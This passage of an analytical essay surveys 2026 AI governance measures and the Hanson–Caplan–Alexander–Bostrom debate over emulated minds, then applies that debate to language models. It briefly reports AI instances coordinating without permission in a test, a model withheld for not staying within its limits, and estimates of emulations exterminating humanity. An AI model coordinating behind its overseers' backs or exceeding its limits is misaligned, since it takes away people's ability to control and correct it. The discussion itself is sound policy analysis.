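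A compulsory wait addresses the mechanism that Yudkowsky feared. If each new model helps build the next, a wait lengthens every round of improvement and gives ideas more time to leak before the leader's next round begins. It would not directly let followers catch up, because they must wait too. The leader slows down but keeps its lead, which may be one reason leaders are willing to propose a wait.

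On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raising them only as safeguards improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company said it wanted a market in which many companies can succeed. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. We would expect this from a competitive model, in which a company may stop alone for a few weeks but will want its rivals bound by the same standards before it stops for longer.

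OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among four equally likely ones. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published this measure for its base models, which have learned only to predict text. Many of the recent gains in reasoning came from further training with rewards, and a limit on the base model's perplexity alone would not restrict those gains.

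Governments have been less willing to set limits. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at a summit in China in November that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

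The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on what Trump calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also includes a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and help both sides share good ways of testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described this understanding on television, but no written statement from the meeting includes it.

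| Measure | Who adopted it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| September pause in training and testing | OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Nothing in law |
| AI talks and incident channel | United States and China | Nothing beyond each side's interest |
| Six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic's own decision |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Trump and Xi | Nothing, and no written text |
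| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | United States | American export law |

Only the last measure is binding, and its purpose is to preserve a lead. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent confirmed after the summit that the United States would keep restricting such chip sales. These controls conflict with the talks, because China has less reason to accept a slower pace while it is behind and the United States is trying to keep it there.

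Promises that nobody can check are most useful on Yudkowsky's moderate slope, where each company holds back mainly because it expects the others to. If AI has cliffs, a company can keep every promise until a discovery makes breaking them worthwhile, so outsiders would need to see inside the companies before that happens. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has since announced at least some form of the same arrangement. Either company can still end its arrangement at any time.

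## How much did the forecasts depend on workers being human?

Hanson expected emulations to own property, sign contracts and guard their reputations because people do. His book could be detailed because social scientists know a lot about how people respond to pay, tiredness, rivalry and age, and a scanned mind that nobody can redesign should respond similarly. Much of that knowledge would not apply if owners scanned only very unusual people or learned to change the scanned minds.

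### What Hanson took from human nature

Hanson based his forecasts about rest on human fatigue. In a passage reproduced in *Book Review*, he notes that people tire by about 0.1% a minute and recover by about 1% with each minute of rest. To stay at the same level, a worker therefore needs a minute of rest for every ten of work, and Hanson expected emulations to need the same. He also expected many copies to last only an hour because of this fatigue.

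Hanson concluded that nearly all working emulations would be close to the best age for their job, measured in years of experience rather than calendar years. Research on artists suggests that painters who work by trial and error do their best work at about 46 to 52, and painters who start from a clear concept at about 24 to 34. An employer could copy a mind saved at its best age, but each copy would still grow older as it worked. Since Hanson expected minds to lose flexibility with experience, he thought emulations would eventually have to retire and live on their savings.

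Hanson's hope for peace between emulations and humans depends partly on retired emulations. Bryan Caplan's Bet On It post *Hanson's Predictions* quotes the argument from Hanson's book. People today do not kill pensioners and take their property, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Retired emulations would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans, so a law that allowed others to rob humans would also threaten retired emulations. The argument holds only if emulations use the same courts and banks as humans and care about their own future.

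Hanson also thought that selection would shape the workforce's values. With wages near subsistence, most workers would descend from able people who value life even when it is hard. This was part of his answer to readers who found the scenario horrifying. He argued that they were imagining themselves in jobs that would be done by copies of people who had agreed to the work.

### Caplan's docile workers

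Caplan accepted that emulations would be copies of people, but asked at Econlib (2016) why owners would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans. *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson's first reply on Overcoming Bias, quotes Caplan's description of them as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If a thousand people supply most of the workforce, owners are choosing one person in eight million. Even a temperament found in only one person in a million would give them 8,000 candidates. Typical human behavior is then a poor guide to how emulations would behave.

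Caplan also expected owners to treat emulations as slaves. In a later Econlib post (2016), he argued that the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an owner doesn't know how much they can do. Copying would remove this uncertainty. The owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and punish any later copy that does less. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he added that docile workers would be even more profitable, because their owner would not have to spend anything on frightening them.

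Hanson's book gives three reasons to expect little slavery, which *Book Review* summarises: the rule of law would be strong, slaves produce less than free workers, and an owner gains little by enslaving someone who already works for subsistence wages. Caplan pointed him to research on the economics of slavery. After reading up on the subject, Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no rationale for the claim that all emulations would be slaves, and even less for the claim that they would lack human-like personalities.

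Caplan replied that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and that humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. This is plausible for the first emulations. But Hanson's point about wages is hard to answer, since a slave needs the same hardware as a free worker. The remaining gain from slavery is easier control, and its size would depend on the job. Obedience is probably worth more in a clerk than in an engineer whose employer needs to hear that a plan won't work.

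### Five random pages

Caplan told Hanson that if owners copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong (Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* quotes the exchange). Hanson challenged him to check randomly chosen pages, and Caplan drew five from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology.

| Page | Subject | Caplan's judgement |
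|---|---|---|
| 189 | Faster growth and innovation | Agrees that growth would be faster, but by a few percentage points a year |
| 216 | Crime, disease and huge cities | Doubts most of it |
| 241 | Clans and large labour markets | Rejects clans, since workers would belong to their owners' teams |
| 304 | Identity, loyalty and excuses | Rejects nearly all of it |
| 336 | Humans as retired owners | Mostly agrees about the early years, but thinks humans would own everything |

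Caplan ended up more inclined to call the book 80% wrong. The figure is weak evidence about the book's accuracy, because he was judging an opponent's work and had no emulations to compare it with. Many of his objections also repeat the same premise, that the workers would be robot-like.

Some of Caplan's objections do not need that premise. On page 216, Hanson expects emulations to be safe from theft and disease on well-designed computers, and Caplan asks why computer viruses would not harm them as germs harm us. Caplan also doubts that workers who meet in virtual reality would crowd into cities, since telecommuting has not changed today's cities much. Hanson has the better argument about cities, because emulations running at a thousand times human speed would wait too long for signals from a distant city to hold an ordinary conversation.

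The test is more useful for showing which parts of the book depend on human motives. Caplan thought robot-like workers would make the page about competition and growth "even more right". Most of the content of the pages about clans and identity depends on those motives.

### Safe or human

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan posed a dilemma about emulations' motives. If emulations are robot-like, humans stay in charge, but it is silly to discuss the emulations' love lives. If they are human-like, Hanson's book may describe them correctly, but they will probably do terrible things to the humans around them.

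His reason is that a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up when generations pass quickly. At Hanson's typical speed, one calendar year contains a thousand years of experience, or about 40 generations of 25 years each. With a 1% risk of war in each generation, the chance of at least one war is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

in the first year and about 55% within two. Caplan thought that the risk would also rise from one generation to the next as emulations developed a separate identity.

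The shared courts and banks Hanson described could lower the risk, but he did not claim they would remove it. After a 2016 debate, Caplan reported that Hanson gave a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments at Econlib (2016) that he had meant "at most" 30%, which is still a very large risk for a future he regards as fairly good.

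### Minds that owners can adjust

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote *Book Review*, doubted that emulations would stay human for long, whoever the first ones were. Hanson assumed engineers could make only small adjustments to a mind. He suggested that emulations might suppress their sexuality to save time, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Alexander pointed out that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already suppress sexuality, and nobody had to understand the whole brain to discover that.

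Drugs affect the whole body and can do lasting damage. An emulation has no body, so its owner could simulate a drug's effect in a single region of the brain, test it on thousands of copies, and restore a saved state if something went wrong. Alexander borrowed an example from a song by Zack Davis, in which an emulated lawyer who drafts contracts starts wondering about philosophy on the job. In Alexander's version, her employer keeps her on and raises her dose of a simulated stimulant until she can think only about contracts. An employer who controlled her brain's reward centre could make her want nothing but contracts, which Alexander considered worse than slavery.

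Hanson's assumption that brains are too complicated to redesign does not rule out crude changes, which need only trial and error. It is less clear whether such changes would make better workers, since a worker whose mind cannot wander may fail to notice that a contract is a mistake. But owners could test how each change affected output, and a worker would keep her enjoyment of philosophy only if it did not reduce hers.

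Alexander thought the process could go much further. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and its chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and other companies like it replace its customers. Output keeps growing, but nobody is left to enjoy it. He called this the Ascended Economy, and saw emulations without leisure as a step towards it.

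### Bostrom's two bad endings

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described how competition could lead to a rich and complicated society in which nothing is conscious. In its first scenario, engineers learn to separate an emulation's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An emulation hires an arithmetic module for its accounts, then a language module, then one that makes its decisions. More efficient rivals displace the emulations that insist on doing everything themselves.

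Bostrom allows that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, in which case human-like minds could survive. In his second scenario the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, art and play disappear because constant drudgery produces more. He doubts that these would survive even as ways of showing off one's qualities, like a peacock's tail, because an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources.

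How quickly this happens depends on how much the pleasures slow growth. If half of an economy doubles every month and the other half grows 10% more slowly because its members keep some leisure, the leisured half's share falls to about 16% after two years. Its members would still be far richer than at the start. Bostrom counts this outcome as a disaster too, because others would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

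Bostrom's remedy is to change what succeeds, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidising minds that keep them. A single country could not do this for long, since rivals without the tax would outgrow it. He concludes that the policy needs a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. The remedy would therefore fail in Hanson's world of many competing powers. But Bostrom's first scenario needs engineers who can take minds apart, which Hanson assumed they could not do during the short emulation era.

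Hanson disagrees with these critics about values as well as forecasts. He advised readers who wanted to prevent the emulation era to look first at what its residents would enjoy and take pride in. In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, about ten years after the book, he says he does not much mind whether the future shares his culture. He wants a much larger civilisation whose members find their lives about as meaningful as most people have found theirs. Caplan's tortured slaves and Bostrom's unconscious modules would fail that standard. The contented lawyer might meet it, although Alexander finds her situation horrible.

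### A character that the developer designs

Hanson has continued to discuss the subject since language models arrived, including in a 2025 Closer To Truth interview, *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, and a 2026 Foresight Institute talk under his book's title. In the Info-Tech interview, he says that emulations are much easier to predict than other AI because we know so much about human brains and their inclinations, while language models could still become a vast range of things. By his own account, then, the detailed social forecasts do not automatically apply to language models.

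A model trained only to continue text can imitate almost any kind of writer, from a patient teacher to a swindler. Its developer then decides what character it should have and rewards answers that fit. Unlike an emulation of a volunteer's brain, the model does not start with a particular person's ambitions or family loyalties, although it can write convincingly about both.

Caplan's prediction about docility fits language models better than emulations, because developers can train a model to be obedient, whereas an owner of emulations has to find a docile person to emulate. Caplan also thought that owners would have little reason to fear a revolt by workers bred to be docile, but what happened in 2026 gives less reason for confidence. Hundreds of instances coordinated without permission in a July test, and OpenAI withheld a model that did not reliably stay within its limits. Training rewards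 behaviour that developers can observe, and a model may behave differently in situations they did not foresee.

Alexander's worry about editing also applies more strongly to language models. Developers can change a model's dispositions with more training, without understanding how its parameters produce them. The moral part of his argument is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows whether a language model experiences anything. The outsourcing Bostrom described is already routine, since agents pass arithmetic to a calculator program and searches to another model.

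A language model's abilities are also harder to infer than a person's. An employer who hires a good lawyer, emulated or not, can assume that she can learn a new filing system or work out an unfamiliar game. Leading language models did badly on ARC Prize's small games, which people can solve. But the best score more than doubled between July and September 2026, so a list of weaknesses soon goes out of date. Employers have to test a model on each kind of work instead of relying on what they know about people.

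An instance of a language model needs no holidays, pay or retirement, and its parameters do not become less flexible with use. Models go out of use because better ones replace them, often within a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was available in July 2026 and its successor in September. This rapid replacement makes trust harder to build than in Hanson's clans, whose members share a long track record. Millions of instances quickly produce a large record of ordinary work, but that record may not apply to the next model because the developer has trained its character again.

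Hanson worries that AIs may be too alike. He says in the interview that they might all inherit our present world culture, so if that culture has bad habits, there would be few competing alternatives to replace it. This is a reasonable concern because a handful of developers train most of the leading models, though they can at least give their models different characters.

He still hopes that shared institutions will keep the peace. If AIs use our law, finance and government, he argues, a plan to seize human property should make each AI worry that its own could be seized next. But current agents own nothing, so this worry doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the companies that own them, which need courts to protect their assets. Agents would have the same reason to respect human property only if the law let them own property, which would also give them resources to use against people.
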